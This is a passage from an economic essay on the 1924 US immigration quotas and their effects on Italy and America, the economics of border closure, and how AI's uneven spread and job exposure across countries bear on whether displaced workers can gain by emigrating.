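Suppose two districts had each sent 20 per cent of their people abroad. If 80 per cent of the first district's emigrants went to the United States, its exposure is 16 per cent. If 10 per cent of the second district's did, its exposure is 2 per cent. The study holds the share of people who emigrated constant, so it compares districts only by where their emigrants went. This works if the choice of destination had little to do with a district's economic prospects. That is plausible, because Italians tended to follow earlier emigrants from the same area. However, most emigrants to the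 United States were southerners, and the south was poorer. The main results hold when the study allows southern districts to follow a different path after 1924.

The people who could no longer go to America seem to have stayed where they were. In a district with 10 points more exposure, the population grew about 4 points faster between censuses. Coluccia and Spadavecchia found no sign that emigrants switched to France, Argentina or Brazil in unusual numbers. Too few people moved to northern Italy to make up the difference. From every southern region, the number who went north in the 1920s was at most a tenth of the number who had gone to the United States in the 1910s.

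Many of those who stayed found factory work. In the same comparison, manufacturing employment grew about 15 points faster, and farm employment changed little or fell slightly. Textile mills and builders took on the most extra workers, while chemical and metal firms took on fewer.

Employers with plenty of workers also had less reason to buy machines. In the more exposed district, the number of electric motors grew about 11 points more slowly, and the number of older mechanical engines about 10 points more slowly. The opposite happened on the Mississippi after the flood of 1927, when planters lost workers and bought equipment. The machinery result is less secure than the population result because the manufacturing censuses counted engines only by province, so Coluccia and Spadavecchia had to estimate the number in each district from the number of workers in each industry.

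Nobody knows how far the quotas lowered Italian wages. Wage records by district do not exist for these years, so Coluccia and Spadavecchia assume that labour became cheaper and infer it from employers' behaviour. By the formula Taylor and Williamson used for the Atlantic economy, which gives only a rough idea, an extra 4 per cent growth in the workforce would lower pay by about 2 per cent if capital were fixed, and by less than 1 per cent if capital could move freely. That is small compared with the loss to someone who could have earned several times as much in New York.

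It is also unclear whether the closure held back Italy's development. Coluccia and Spadavecchia think it did, because firms put off modernising. But Fontana, Manacorda and colleagues (2025), in *Outmigration and Long‑Run Economic Development*, found that the Italian areas with the most emigration between 1890 and 1920 were poorer, less educated and more thinly populated at the end of the twentieth century. They conclude that losing so many people slowed the move from farming into industry. Both groups agree that factory employment grew faster where people stayed, but they disagree about whether having more factory workers with fewer machines counted as progress. Neither can settle this for the 1920s, because no output figures by district exist before 1936.

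### Did American workers gain?

American supporters of the quotas expected lower immigration to raise pay for workers already in the country. Abramitzky and colleagues tested this across 460 local labour markets. They used a similar method to the Italian study, but compared places that received migrants instead of places that sent them. If two areas had the same number of immigrants in 1900, but those in one were Italian and those in the other were German, the quotas cut off new arrivals mainly in the first.

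American-born men who stayed in areas that lost more immigrants did no better financially than similar men elsewhere. The census did not record income until 1940, so the study bases this comparison on incomes predicted from each man's occupation, age and state. An earlier version, *The Effects of Immigration on the Economy*, reported that their earnings fell.

Supporters of the quotas had mainly promised higher pay within the same job, which a predicted income cannot show. Manufacturing records from 246 cities do show average pay, and the results are slightly more favourable to the quotas. When the foreign-born share of an area fell by one percentage point, factory wages rose by about 1 per cent. This estimate is barely statistically significant, and it covers immigrant workers as well as the American-born.

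In the cities, other people took the immigrants' places. For every 1.5 immigrants per hundred residents that an urban area lost, 2.6 other workers arrived. About a quarter of these came from Canada, Mexico and the Caribbean, and most of the rest were Americans from other parts of the country. Many settled in the suburbs, which may explain why the economist Marco Tabellini, who studied only central cities, found no such inflow. Presumably wages rose at first and drew in newcomers, whose competition then erased the gain, much as Malthus expected new people to fill the vacuum that emigrants left at home.

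Farmers made do with fewer workers by planting more wheat, which needed less labour, in place of hay and corn. For each point of exposure, their spending on hired labour fell by about 3.5 per cent, but the value of their farms did not fall. Mine owners could not adapt in the same way, because machines that could do the drilling and loading did not become common until the 1940s. In 1900, 41 per cent of their workers were foreign-born, and mining shrank in the states that lost the most immigrants.

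All these results compare one area with another, so they would not show a nationwide rise in wages. The study is strong evidence that the places losing immigrants gained no advantage over other places, but much weaker evidence that American workers as a whole gained nothing.

### Jobs for Black southerners

Black southerners, who had been shut out of northern industry, were among those who gained from the closure. Few had moved north in the fifty years after slavery ended in 1865, even though wages were far higher there. In *When the Tide Turned* (1997), the economist William Collins argues that European immigration was a large part of the reason. Northern employers could fill their factories with Europeans, and most preferred to. Collins found that Black migrants moved north when and where fewer immigrants were arriving. If Congress had restricted immigration earlier, the Great Migration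 would probably have started earlier too.

The timing supports this. The First World War stopped most European immigration, and northern firms soon began to recruit in the South. The quotas then kept those jobs open to southern workers after the war. Black Americans could move north without crossing a national border, so the laws that shut out Italian labourers gave Black workers more opportunity to leave the South.

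In their main estimates, Abramitzky and colleagues do not find that cities more exposed to the quotas attracted more non-white workers, after controlling for each city's total immigrant share. Without that control, the link reappears. They suspect the result is fragile because most non-white migrants went to five to ten big cities. Collins's account also concerns immigrants in general, and the control removes most of the difference between cities with many immigrants and cities with few. The national timing seems to deserve more weight than a comparison that depends on a handful of cities.

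### Why did the United States close the door?

Williamson reports that 86 per cent of Congress favoured tighter immigration rules in the first vote on the question, in 1897. That bill would have required immigrants to pass a literacy test, and President Cleveland vetoed it. Congress imposed the test in 1917, but by then so many Europeans could read that it kept out few of them.

In *Racism, Xenophobia or Markets?* (1996), Timmer and Williamson argue that economic change explains this long build-up. They scored the immigration policies of the United States, Canada, Australia, Argentina and Brazil from 1860 to 1930. On their scale, as described in Econlib's *How Open Borders Died in Five Countries*, a government scores +5 if it pays immigrants' passages and supports them on arrival, and −5 if it uses quotas and literacy tests. All five countries became less welcoming, though outside the United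 States this often meant ending subsidies rather than keeping people out.

The best predictor of changes in the scores was the wage of unskilled workers divided by average income, and governments tightened the rules as this ratio fell. The ratio can fall even when wages rise. If a labourer's wage goes from 60 to 66 while average income goes from 100 to 132, the labourer is better off but earns 50 per cent of the average instead of 60. In the United States and Australia, the ratio fell by nearly half between 1870 and 1913. Most immigrants were unskilled, so they competed with labourers and raised the incomes of landowners and employers.

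Countries also became stricter when immigrants came from poorer places, and when rival destinations became stricter. Argentina tended to copy Australia, Canada and Brazil, for example, perhaps because migrants turned away by one country would try another. The number of immigrants had no consistent effect. According to O'Rourke, ethnic differences between immigrants and residents had no consistent effect either, once the study allowed for economic conditions.

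That last result is hard to reconcile with the laws themselves. A government that only wanted to protect labourers' wages had no reason to prefer Germans to Sicilians, or to bar the Chinese forty years before it set quotas for Europeans. One difficulty is that Timmer and Williamson judged the "quality" of immigrants by wages in their home countries. Southern and eastern Europe was poorer than the older sources of immigrants and more foreign to most Americans, so the wage measure partly captures foreignness too. The two are difficult to separate with only five countries. Keeling also points out that Hatton and Williamson's later book names racial and cultural prejudice as the strongest influence on attitudes to immigrants.

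Keeling's main objection is about timing. Just before the First World War, American officials were still turning away only about 2 per cent of arriving Europeans. Nearly all the effective restriction came between 1915 and 1924, by which time the relative pay of labourers had been falling for decades. The war encouraged suspicion of foreigners and showed that industry could manage without mass immigration. Congress passed the first quota law during the sharp recession of 1920–21, when many Americans were out of work. But it made the quotas permanent and much tighter in 1924, after the economy had recovered, so unemployment can explain at most the timing of the first quotas.

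The most plausible reading is that falling relative pay built support for restricting immigration, that war and recession turned this support into a majority, and that prejudice largely determined who was excluded.

### When the same shock cuts jobs and closes borders

In the cases that Timmer and Williamson studied, immigration was one cause of the fall in labourers' relative pay. But if voters respond to such a fall whatever its cause, a technology that hurts workers in the destination country could also lead it to restrict immigration. The technology would then both reduce the number of jobs for migrants and make it harder for them to get in.

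When the gain from moving and the chance of a visa both fall, the two effects multiply. Suppose moving would raise a worker's income by 100 and the worker has an 80 per cent chance of getting a visa. Applying is then worth 80 on average. If a new technology halves the gain from moving, this falls to 40. If the destination's government also cuts the chance of a visa to 20 per cent, it falls to 10, and many people will not bother to apply. Because countries copy one another's restrictions, the second-best destination may close as well.

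Survey evidence gives some support to the idea that competition for jobs affects attitudes to immigration. O'Rourke describes a 1995 survey of 24 countries in which less skilled people were more opposed to immigration than others, especially in rich countries, where immigrants are more likely to compete with them. The difference nearly disappeared among people outside the labour force, which suggests that it didn't merely reflect schooling or manners. In Latvia and the Philippines, where theory predicts that skilled workers have more to lose from immigration, the skilled were slightly more hostile to it. Some of immigration's usual supporters might therefore turn against it if a technology mainly hurt office workers.

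No study has traced the whole chain from a new machine to lower relative pay to a closed border. Whether a new machine lowers relative pay depends on the machine, and the evidence that lower relative pay leads to closed borders comes from a few countries a century ago. Governments can also respond in other ways. O'Rourke notes that before 1914 many European states introduced accident insurance, pensions and limits on working hours, and that Belgian unions agreed to support free trade in return. Similar protections might keep a border open to migrants, but free migration differs from free trade, and nobody has shown that they would.

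### Britain and the United States since 2025

Britain and the United States have both recently made it harder to come for work. In July 2025 Britain limited most skilled-worker visas to graduate-level jobs, raised the usual minimum salary to £41,700 and stopped employers from recruiting care workers abroad. In January 2026 it raised the English requirement for new skilled workers. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, at first for a year, on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States. Technology companies use H-1B visas to hire foreign programmers and engineers. Since February 2026, the visa lottery has also favoured applicants with higher pay.

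Net migration to Britain and the United States was already falling before the new work-visa rules. The Office for National Statistics put Britain's at 204,000 in the year to June 2025, down from 649,000 a year earlier and a peak of 944,000 in the year to March 2023. The Census Bureau estimated that American net immigration fell from 2.7 million in the year to June 2024 to 1.3 million in the following year, and expected about 320,000 in the year after that if the trend continued. Much of the decline up to June 2025 came from restrictions on the families of students and care workers in Britain, which began in 2024, and from tighter border control and fewer humanitarian admissions in the United States.

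This episode does not fit Timmer and Williamson's theory very well. In the United States, the lowest wages grew faster than middle wages after 2020, so the relative pay of unskilled workers was recovering when the country turned against immigration. Unemployment was also low by past standards. The number of arrivals, which had little effect in the historical data, seems a more likely cause in both countries.

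Neither government gave AI as a main reason for its restrictions. In its white paper of May 2025, the British government blamed employers who recruited abroad instead of training people at home. In his H-1B proclamation, Trump accused outsourcing firms of replacing Americans with cheaper foreign workers, but he also cited a 6.1 per cent unemployment rate among recent computer science graduates. If AI is partly responsible for that rate, it has already helped to justify a restriction without being named, and the restriction falls on the occupation that AI has changed most.

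Some politicians also argue that immigration slows innovation. In a speech in March 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance said that cheap labour, including immigrant labour, was a drug that had kept Western firms from innovating. The growers who bought tomato harvesters after the braceros left, and the Italian mills that put off buying motors when emigration stopped, suggest that he is right about how employers respond to cheap labour. On that view, a government that expects machines to do more of the work has another reason to refuse the immigrants who would once have come to do it.

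## Is AI reaching all countries at the same time?

Closed borders harm displaced workers most when the destination country still has jobs for them. Whether it does depends partly on how soon AI affects that country relative to their own.

AI could reach every country "at the same time" in four senses. It could be available everywhere, so that anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. People everywhere could use it to the same extent. It could be capable of doing the work of the same occupations in every country. Or it could destroy jobs everywhere at once. Only the last would be a common shock. A country can have AI for years before its employers need fewer people, and it can also lose jobs to AI used in another country.

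### How quickly earlier technologies spread

New technologies used to take decades to reach most of the world. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and estimated that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the work to 25 technologies and measured separately how late each one arrived and how much people then used it.

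Comin and Mestieri compared the curves that show a technology's use over time in each country. The curves have much the same shape everywhere, with use growing quickly after a technology arrives and then more slowly. A late arrival shifts the curve to the right, and the size of the shift is the adoption lag. If a country uses the technology less even after it has had time to spread, the whole curve sits lower. They call the height of the curve the intensity of use. They adjust for national income and measure intensity against the average of 17 "Western" countries, a group that includes Japan.

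| Technology | Invented | Average years until arrival | Intensity of use in the average country, as % of the Western level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 73 | 63 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

New technologies have come to reach different countries at closer to the same time. The trends Comin and Mestieri estimate imply that a technology invented in 1820 typically took 37 years to reach Western countries and 79 years to reach the others. For one invented in 1980, the figures are about 11 and 15 years, so the gap shrinks from 42 years to about 4.

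Western and non-Western countries have diverged in how intensively they use new technologies. On the estimated trend, non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 about 55 per cent as much as Western ones did, and one invented in 1980 only about 25 per cent as much. The table shows higher figures for computers and the internet, partly because its averages include Western countries. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in when technologies arrived and how much they were used account for three quarters of the growth in the income gap between the two groups from 1820 to 2000. Late arrival accounted for most of this effect in the nineteenth century, and low use for most of it in the twentieth.

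*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) added newer technologies, including 4G mobile networks, which took an average of only two years to arrive. In its estimates, developing countries used 4G more intensively than rich ones. But the 4G data cover only 32 countries and count everyone within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. The data show that networks can now spread very quickly, but they are weak evidence that poorer countries have caught up in using them.

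In the past, new technology spread slowly between countries, which helped keep job losses local, but emigration did not depend on this delay. English threshers and Prussian farmhands mostly moved to places with more machines, because those places were also short of labour. When a technology spreads quickly, workers can no longer move to places it hasn't reached, but some places may still have more work than others.

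### Where people use AI

Generative AI, which produces text, computer code or images, needs no new network because people use it over the internet on devices they already have. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in China or Russia, but people there can use domestic ones such as DeepSeek and GigaChat. By historical standards, AI has become available almost everywhere almost at once, at least to people who are online.

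Microsoft publishes the widest comparison of actual AI use, covering 147 economies according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). A Thai news report from RYT9 (28 September 2026) and a Chinese one from IT之家, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), give its figures for April to June 2026. In the table, the Global North and Global South are Microsoft's groups of richer and poorer countries.

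| Country or group | People aged 15–64 who used generative AI, April–June 2026 (%) |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 64.3 |
| South Korea | 40.6 |
| United States | 33.0 |
| Global North | 28.8 |
| Japan | 24.7 |
| World | 18.8 |
| Global South | 16.2 |
| Thailand | 13.4 |

The two reports disagree about the United Arab Emirates. IT之家 gives 70.1 per cent, which was Microsoft's figure for the previous quarter.

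AI use varies almost as much among rich countries as it does between rich and poor ones. In France, Norway and Ireland, nearly half of working-age people use AI, about twice the share in Japan. The United States, where companies developed many of the leading models, ranks only 21st.

In the first quarter of 2026, AI use was 27.5 per cent in developed countries and 15.4 per cent in developing ones, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). The gap of 12.1 percentage points was 1.5 points wider than in the second half of 2025, and it grew to 12.6 points in the second quarter of 2026. But poorer countries kept pace in proportional terms, since people in developed countries were about 1.8 times as likely to use AI in both quarters. Microsoft attributes the divide to poor access to the internet, electricity and basic digital skills.

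AI use in the Global South is 56 per cent of use in the Global North. This is close to the 47 per cent that Comin and Mestieri found for the average past technology. The measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but AI so far resembles other recent technologies, which arrived quickly and then spread unevenly.

Microsoft's figures also leave out how much each person uses AI. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) counts anyone who used a generative AI product during the period, so a student who asks one question counts the same as a programmer who uses it all day. Microsoft estimates the totals from anonymous data on its own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

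### Which countries have exposed jobs

Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, estimated how much of the work in 141 countries AI could speed up or do. They start from exposure scores for occupations, which researchers at the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, built from a Polish list of almost 30,000 work tasks. Workers rated how far AI could automate a sample of the tasks, experts reviewed the ratings, and a model predicted the rest. A country's exposure is the average score of its workers:

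exposure = Σ (workers in an occupation × the occupation's score) ÷ all workers

Suppose office jobs score 0.40 for exposure to AI and all other jobs score 0.15. A country with 10 per cent of its workers in offices has an average exposure of 0.175, and one with 60 per cent in offices has an average of 0.30. Because each job has the same score everywhere, the countries' averages differ only because their people do different jobs.

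Luxembourg, with its large financial sector, is the most exposed country at 0.37, and Singapore is close behind. Burundi is the least exposed at 0.14. The share of workers in white-collar jobs explains 91 per cent of the variation in exposure between countries, while income per head explains 77 per cent. The first link is strong partly because white-collar occupations have high exposure scores to begin with, but employment does differ widely between countries. Office and other knowledge work makes up 61 per cent of jobs in the United States, 14 per cent in India and 5 per cent in Mozambique, where 73 per cent of workers farm.

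Even Burundi's low figure may be too high, because few of the workers behind it are likely to lose their livelihoods to AI chatbots. Nearly 70 per cent of the figure comes from subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers, who have low scores but make up most of the workforce.

Murugan and colleagues checked their estimates against data from three AI companies. In countries where exposure was 0.10 higher, the share of people using AI was about 20 percentage points higher in Microsoft's data, and use of Anthropic's Claude per working-age person was 12 times as high. The most exposed fifth of countries ranked near the top for use of OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the least exposed fifth near the bottom. Exposure explained 61 per cent of the variation in Microsoft's figures, 77 per cent in Anthropic's and 81 per cent in OpenAI's rankings.

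The trend line for Claude implies about 300 times as much use in Luxembourg as in Burundi. Claude is only one product, and fewer people in poor countries can afford a subscription, but the gap suggests that heavy use at work is far more unequal than occasional use.

Murugan and colleagues' exposure measure fits the company data, but this does not show that exposed jobs cause people to use AI. Once they allowed for income and the share of white-collar workers, the measure explained almost nothing more. Rich countries with many office workers use AI more, and the data cannot separate the reasons.

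### Do the same occupations have the same exposure everywhere?

Bookkeepers who use accounting software do different tasks from those who use paper ledgers. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) used a language model to judge whether employers could feasibly automate each of 18,797 tasks under the conditions of 124 economies. They counted all forms of automation, including robots and simple software.

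They then ranked the occupations in each country by exposure and compared each ranking with the American one. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order. The median correlation was 0.95 in high-income countries and 0.76 in low-income ones. The order in rich countries is nearly the same as in the United States, while the order in poor countries is similar but has many exceptions. In low-income countries, 43 per cent of tasks were exposed under American conditions but not under local ones. AI was central to about 35 per cent of the exposed tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70 per cent in the richest.

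The language model's scores improved predictions of how many firms used AI in 19 of 23 European countries, though its judgements about Malawi or Laos could simply repeat what people have written about poor countries. Garg and colleagues also cover China, which Murugan and colleagues left out for lack of employment data. China had the largest share of exposed tasks of any country, at 62 per cent.

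In *Disruption without Dividend?*, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) reach a similar conclusion from surveys of workers in 46 countries. People in poorer countries do less analysis and problem-solving, and more routine and manual work, than people with the same job title in rich countries. When Gmyrek and colleagues adjusted exposure for these differences, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell in the rankings, and Japan and Singapore rose. Part of the difference may be out of date, because most of the surveys in poorer countries date from 2012 to 2016, and computers have since become more common at work.

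### Why poorer countries could lose jobs before they gain

About 15 per cent of workers in low-income countries have jobs exposed to generative AI, compared with 32 per cent in high-income countries. Gmyrek and colleagues argue that this lower exposure may not protect poorer countries, because the jobs AI could replace are mostly online already, while many of the jobs it could make more productive are not.

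The distinction between the two kinds of jobs depends on how many of their tasks AI could do. If AI could do nearly all of them, as with many clerical jobs, an employer may no longer need the worker. If it could do only some, as with many managers and shop assistants, it is more likely to help the worker do the rest.

Shop assistants make up 6.7 per cent of employment in Poland and 5.1 per cent in Guinea-Bissau. AI could help both groups answer customers or keep track of stock. Nearly all the Polish assistants have internet access, but only 4 per cent of those in Guinea-Bissau do. Across 49 countries, 67 million of the 442 million workers whom AI could help in this way are offline. By contrast, about 13 per cent of graduates in low-income countries have jobs that AI could largely automate, and 72 per cent of that group are online.

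Clerical jobs are a small share of employment in poor countries, but they are among the better ones. In today's rich countries, office work gave many women and young people a way into steady employment. Gmyrek and colleagues fear a "white-collar bypass", in which AI does this work before poorer countries have created many of the jobs. The loss would be hard to see in employment statistics because nobody would be laid off.

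The argument is plausible, but it is a forecast based on exposure and internet access. The surveys mostly record whether people have internet access at home or for private use, and for 18 countries Gmyrek and colleagues had to predict access with a model. An employer also needs more than an internet connection to replace a clerk with AI. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak data, skills, management and institutions among the obstacles to using AI productively, and these could delay job losses as well as gains. Low wages also give employers less reason to automate. Californian growers, for example, ignored the tomato harvester while they had low-paid braceros.

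Work for foreign clients is the main exception, because those clients may be quick to adopt AI even if the worker's own country is slow. Gmyrek and colleagues cite research by Betai and Chen on a large online marketplace where most clients are in rich countries and most workers in developing ones. After the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the number of outsourced positions fell by 39 per cent on average and the value of contracts by 48 per cent. Work that AI could automate fell most. A fairly small group of freelancers moved to more complex and valuable work.

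India and the Philippines do much of the call-centre work for other countries, so some of their employees could also lose their jobs because an American company bought AI software. Murugan and colleagues cite a study in which AI helped the staff of a large call centre resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour. If the number of problems stayed the same, the company would need 13 per cent fewer hours of work.

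### Are the jobs disappearing?

The best evidence on employment concerns young workers in a few rich countries, and it is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that in the United States, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Gmyrek and colleagues cite the same economists' 2025 estimate of about 13 per cent, which allowed for conditions at individual firms.

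A gap of 19 per cent can arise when fewer than 19 per cent of the exposed jobs have gone. If employment in exposed jobs fell from 100 to 90 while employment in other jobs grew from 100 to 111, the gap would be 19 per cent, though only a tenth of the exposed jobs had disappeared. The economists did not find widespread displacement.

In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026). But the bank found no discernible fall in the total number of people employed. Employers may be hiring older people instead, using more temporary contracts, or losing fewer existing staff.

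Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Young Canadians were finding fewer jobs, but hiring also fell in occupations with little exposure to AI, which points to a generally weak labour market. Central banks were raising interest rates sharply when ChatGPT appeared, so a fall in hiring that began in late 2022 could have more than one cause. The American and French comparisons between occupations help separate these causes, but higher interest rates may have hurt technology firms and other employers of exposed workers more than most.

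If AI is responsible, employers seem to be adjusting mainly by hiring fewer beginners. Chinese competition had a similar effect on American factories, where much of the long-run fall in employment came from young men who never took factory jobs. This change is easy to miss at first because few people are dismissed, and it affects young people, who have usually been the most willing to emigrate.

Online freelance work has fallen much more, but it is a poor guide to other jobs because a client can stop ordering translations, while an employer has to dismiss a translator or wait for them to leave. Murugan and colleagues did not try to measure AI's effect on jobs or wages across countries because the data are still too limited. There is therefore no good evidence yet on whether AI is destroying jobs in rich and poor countries at the same time.

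### For whom is AI a common shock?

AI could affect office jobs in much the same way across rich countries, because the same occupations are exposed, the tools are available everywhere, and office work is a large part of employment. The timing is less certain. Use is almost twice as high in Singapore as in the United States, and the early signs of lost jobs are clearer in the United States and France than in Canada. One country could therefore be hiring while another cuts back, but probably for years rather than decades.

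For the workforce as a whole, AI is much less of a common shock between rich and poor countries. It poses little direct threat to farmers in Mozambique, though some families could lose money if relatives abroad lose their jobs to AI. Among educated workers, the difference between countries nearly disappears. Gmyrek and colleagues find that 32.5 per cent of graduates in low-income countries have exposed jobs, compared with 37.7 per cent in high-income countries. The true difference is probably larger, because some of the jobs in poorer countries involve tasks that AI cannot yet do there, but it is still small compared with the difference between a graduate and a farmer in the same country.

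Women are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries where Murugan and colleagues could compare them, mainly because more women do office and sales work. In the Philippines, exposure is 0.30 for women and 0.22 for men. That difference is about as large as the difference in overall exposure between Russia (0.30) and Tajikistan (0.22). Occupation is therefore a better guide than nationality to which workers are exposed. Generative AI can do little of a builder's work, so a clerk in Manila is closer in exposure to a clerk in Paris than to a builder in either city.

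## Can workers displaced by AI still gain by moving abroad?

Some occupations are much more exposed to AI than others, so how much a displaced worker can gain by emigrating depends on the job they get abroad as well as on how rich the destination country is.

### The same job in another country

Suppose a programmer has a 90 per cent chance of work at $1,500 a month at home and an 80 per cent chance at $6,000 a month abroad. Moving raises expected monthly pay from $1,350 to $4,800. If AI halves the chance of work in both countries, moving raises expected pay from $675 to $2,400. The gain falls by half, from $3,450 to $1,725 a month, but is still more than the $1,500 wage at home.

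Few programmers can move abroad before finding work, because most rich countries admit them only with a job offer. Those whom AI has made hard to employ therefore don't get a visa. Beginners are at a further disadvantage in the United States, where employers seem to be hiring fewer of them and the visa lottery now favours better-paid applicants. An experienced programmer who uses AI well may still gain as much from moving as before.

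Workers gain less by moving between rich countries. A clerk who loses a job to AI in Manchester would find similar pay in Munich, and employers there can buy the same software. Moving would help only while German firms were slower to use it, and the clerk would need some of that time to learn German.

Office jobs will change in different ways. *Demographic change, technology change and migration* (Hirsch, 2026) cites research by David Autor and Neil Thompson on two kinds of clerk. Automation removed the routine part of accounting clerks' work. The remaining work needed more expertise, so their pay rose and demand for them fell. Inventory clerks lost the more expert part of their work, so their pay fell and demand for them rose. A newcomer would probably find it easier to get work as an inventory clerk, but would earn less.

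### Care, building and farm work

Demand looks stronger for manual work. In a 2025 World Economic Forum survey that Hirsch reports, the ten jobs employers expected to grow most over five years included farmworkers, delivery drivers, builders, shop assistants, food workers and nurses. But employers expected to need fewer cleaners, caretakers, cashiers and security guards, and migrants do many of those jobs too.

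Migrants who get such work gain a great deal. Pritchett (2025), in *Falling Fertility, Rising Ageing, and Global Labor Mobility*, reviews studies of people with modest schooling who moved from poor to rich countries. Their real wages rose to between three and ten times their earlier level, most often about five times. Some of the studies use visa lotteries, which choose migrants by chance, so the gain cannot simply reflect the talent of those who left.

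If a carer can earn five times as much abroad, pay there would have to fall by 80 per cent, while pay at home stayed the same, before she stopped gaining from the move. No forecast of AI's effect on care work comes near that. The bigger risk for a migrant is that the job or the visa disappears.

Competition for these jobs would be fierce if borders opened. Pritchett cites Gallup polls that asked people around the world whether they would like to move permanently and where. If everyone who wanted to move went where they wanted, the number of young people in a typical high-wage country would roughly double. Not all of them would actually move, but even a fraction would fill many vacancies, and a displaced clerk would be competing with people who already know how to build a wall or nurse a patient.

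### Changing occupation as well as country

A displaced clerk in Paris who is willing to become a carer can do so in Paris, so emigrating adds little. A clerk in Manila who becomes a carer at home might take a pay cut, while a care job in Rome could pay several times as much as the old office job. Displaced office workers in poorer countries therefore have the most to gain from changing both occupation and country, though the move also takes them the most work, because they need a new qualification, a foreign authority that accepts it and often a new language.

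People train for jobs abroad when they expect to get them. When the United States temporarily issued more visas to nurses between 2000 and 2007, so many Filipinos enrolled in nursing schools that the Philippines ended up with more nurses, even after subtracting those who left (Clemens 2025, *From Root Causes to Shared Gains*). But these were mostly students choosing a first career. A 45-year-old bookkeeper has fewer years to recover the cost of training, and may finish the course after the visas have run out.

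Emigration of this kind can also help those who stay. Clemens cites an estimate that real income per head in low-income countries is 6.7 per cent higher than it would be without emigration, mainly because the chance to leave encourages education and because emigrants pass on knowledge and business contacts. AI could weaken the incentive to study. If a degree in accounting no longer leads to a job in London, fewer families will pay for one, and nursing may not attract enough extra students to make up the difference.

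Waiting at home for another office job is not always better than moving abroad. In Mali, 55 per cent of university-educated workers under 25 who want full-time work can find only part-time work or none. The figure is 45 per cent in Yemen and 30 per cent in Uganda. This shortage of graduate jobs existed before AI had much effect in these countries.

AI might make moving abroad easier, though nobody has yet measured by how much. Clemens, Dempster and Calderone, in *Leveraging AI to Expand Skilled Labour Mobility*, point out that foreign workers often wait months for an authority to recognise their qualifications. AI can translate certificates, look for signs of fraud and compare qualifications between countries. It can also set practical tests for refugees who have lost their papers. Dempster warns that the tools will work less well for rarer languages and for countries that publish little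 about their training, and thinks officials should make the final decision.

Training is harder to fix. Dempster reports that fewer than a third of vocational training programmes clearly raise employment and earnings. Clemens proposes that destination countries help pay for training in origin countries, both for people who will leave and for those who will stay. Since 2024, Italy has approved 101 projects of roughly this kind in 29 countries to train about 10,000 workers, far fewer than the millions of clerks whose work AI could do.

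### How many workers do ageing countries need?

The main argument that displaced workers will still be able to gain by moving abroad is that populations are ageing. Clemens argues that labour is becoming scarce worldwide because women now have too few children on average to replace the population. Without migration, Italy and South Korea would have only 1.3 or 1.4 workers for each retired person in twenty years. Middle-income countries are ageing even faster. Between 2026 and 2046, the number of working-age people per older person would fall from 8.0 to 4.1 in Mexico and from 6.7 to 3.4 in Vietnam. Some countries that now send migrants may therefore soon want to keep their workers.

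Pritchett studied 32 rich democracies in Europe, North America, Asia and the Pacific. Without migration, their population aged 15 to 64 would fall from 667 million in 2020 to 547 million in 2050, while their population aged 65 and over would rise from 204 million to 315 million. Over the same period, Africa would gain about 800 million working-age people.

Researchers turn these projections into a shortage of workers with a simple formula:

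extra workers needed = target ratio × people over 65 − workers available

Published estimates of worker shortages differ widely because they use different targets for the number of workers per older person and cover different countries. If a country has 10 million people over 65 and 14 million workers, a target of 2.5 workers per older person implies a shortage of 11 million, while a target of 2 implies 6 million. The largest estimate, from World Bank slides by Ozden, covers upper-middle-income countries as well as rich ones.

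| Estimate | Countries | Target for 2050 | Extra workers needed (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pritchett | 32 rich democracies | At least 2.12 workers per person over 65 | 197 |
| Pritchett | 32 rich democracies | Each country's 2020 ratio | 351 |
| Clemens and colleagues | OECD members | Current ratio | 400 |
| Ozden | High- and upper-middle-income | 2.5 workers per person over 65 | 750 |

These figures show how many workers it would take to keep the ratio of workers to older people at a chosen level if each worker produced no more than today. They are not forecasts of vacancies. In Pritchett's 32 countries, the ratio falls from 2.55 workers per older person to 1.49. If workers and older people shared output equally, each worker would have to produce 20 per cent more by 2050 to keep everyone's living standard at its 2020 level. That is about 0.6 per cent a year, which AI could plausibly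 supply. But people also expect to get richer, and software that speeds up report writing does not do physical care work such as washing and lifting frail patients.

Clemens replies that automation raises growth only temporarily, because lasting growth depends on new ideas and a shrinking population has fewer people to think of them. This argument is weaker now that AI systems do some research. Clemens also imagines a village with a farm owner, a labourer and a pensioner. The labourer may pay little tax, but without him the farm would produce much less and the owner could not pay for the pension. The example shows why counting only a migrant's own taxes understates their contribution. But if a machine could do the labourer's work, the owner could pay for the pension without him.

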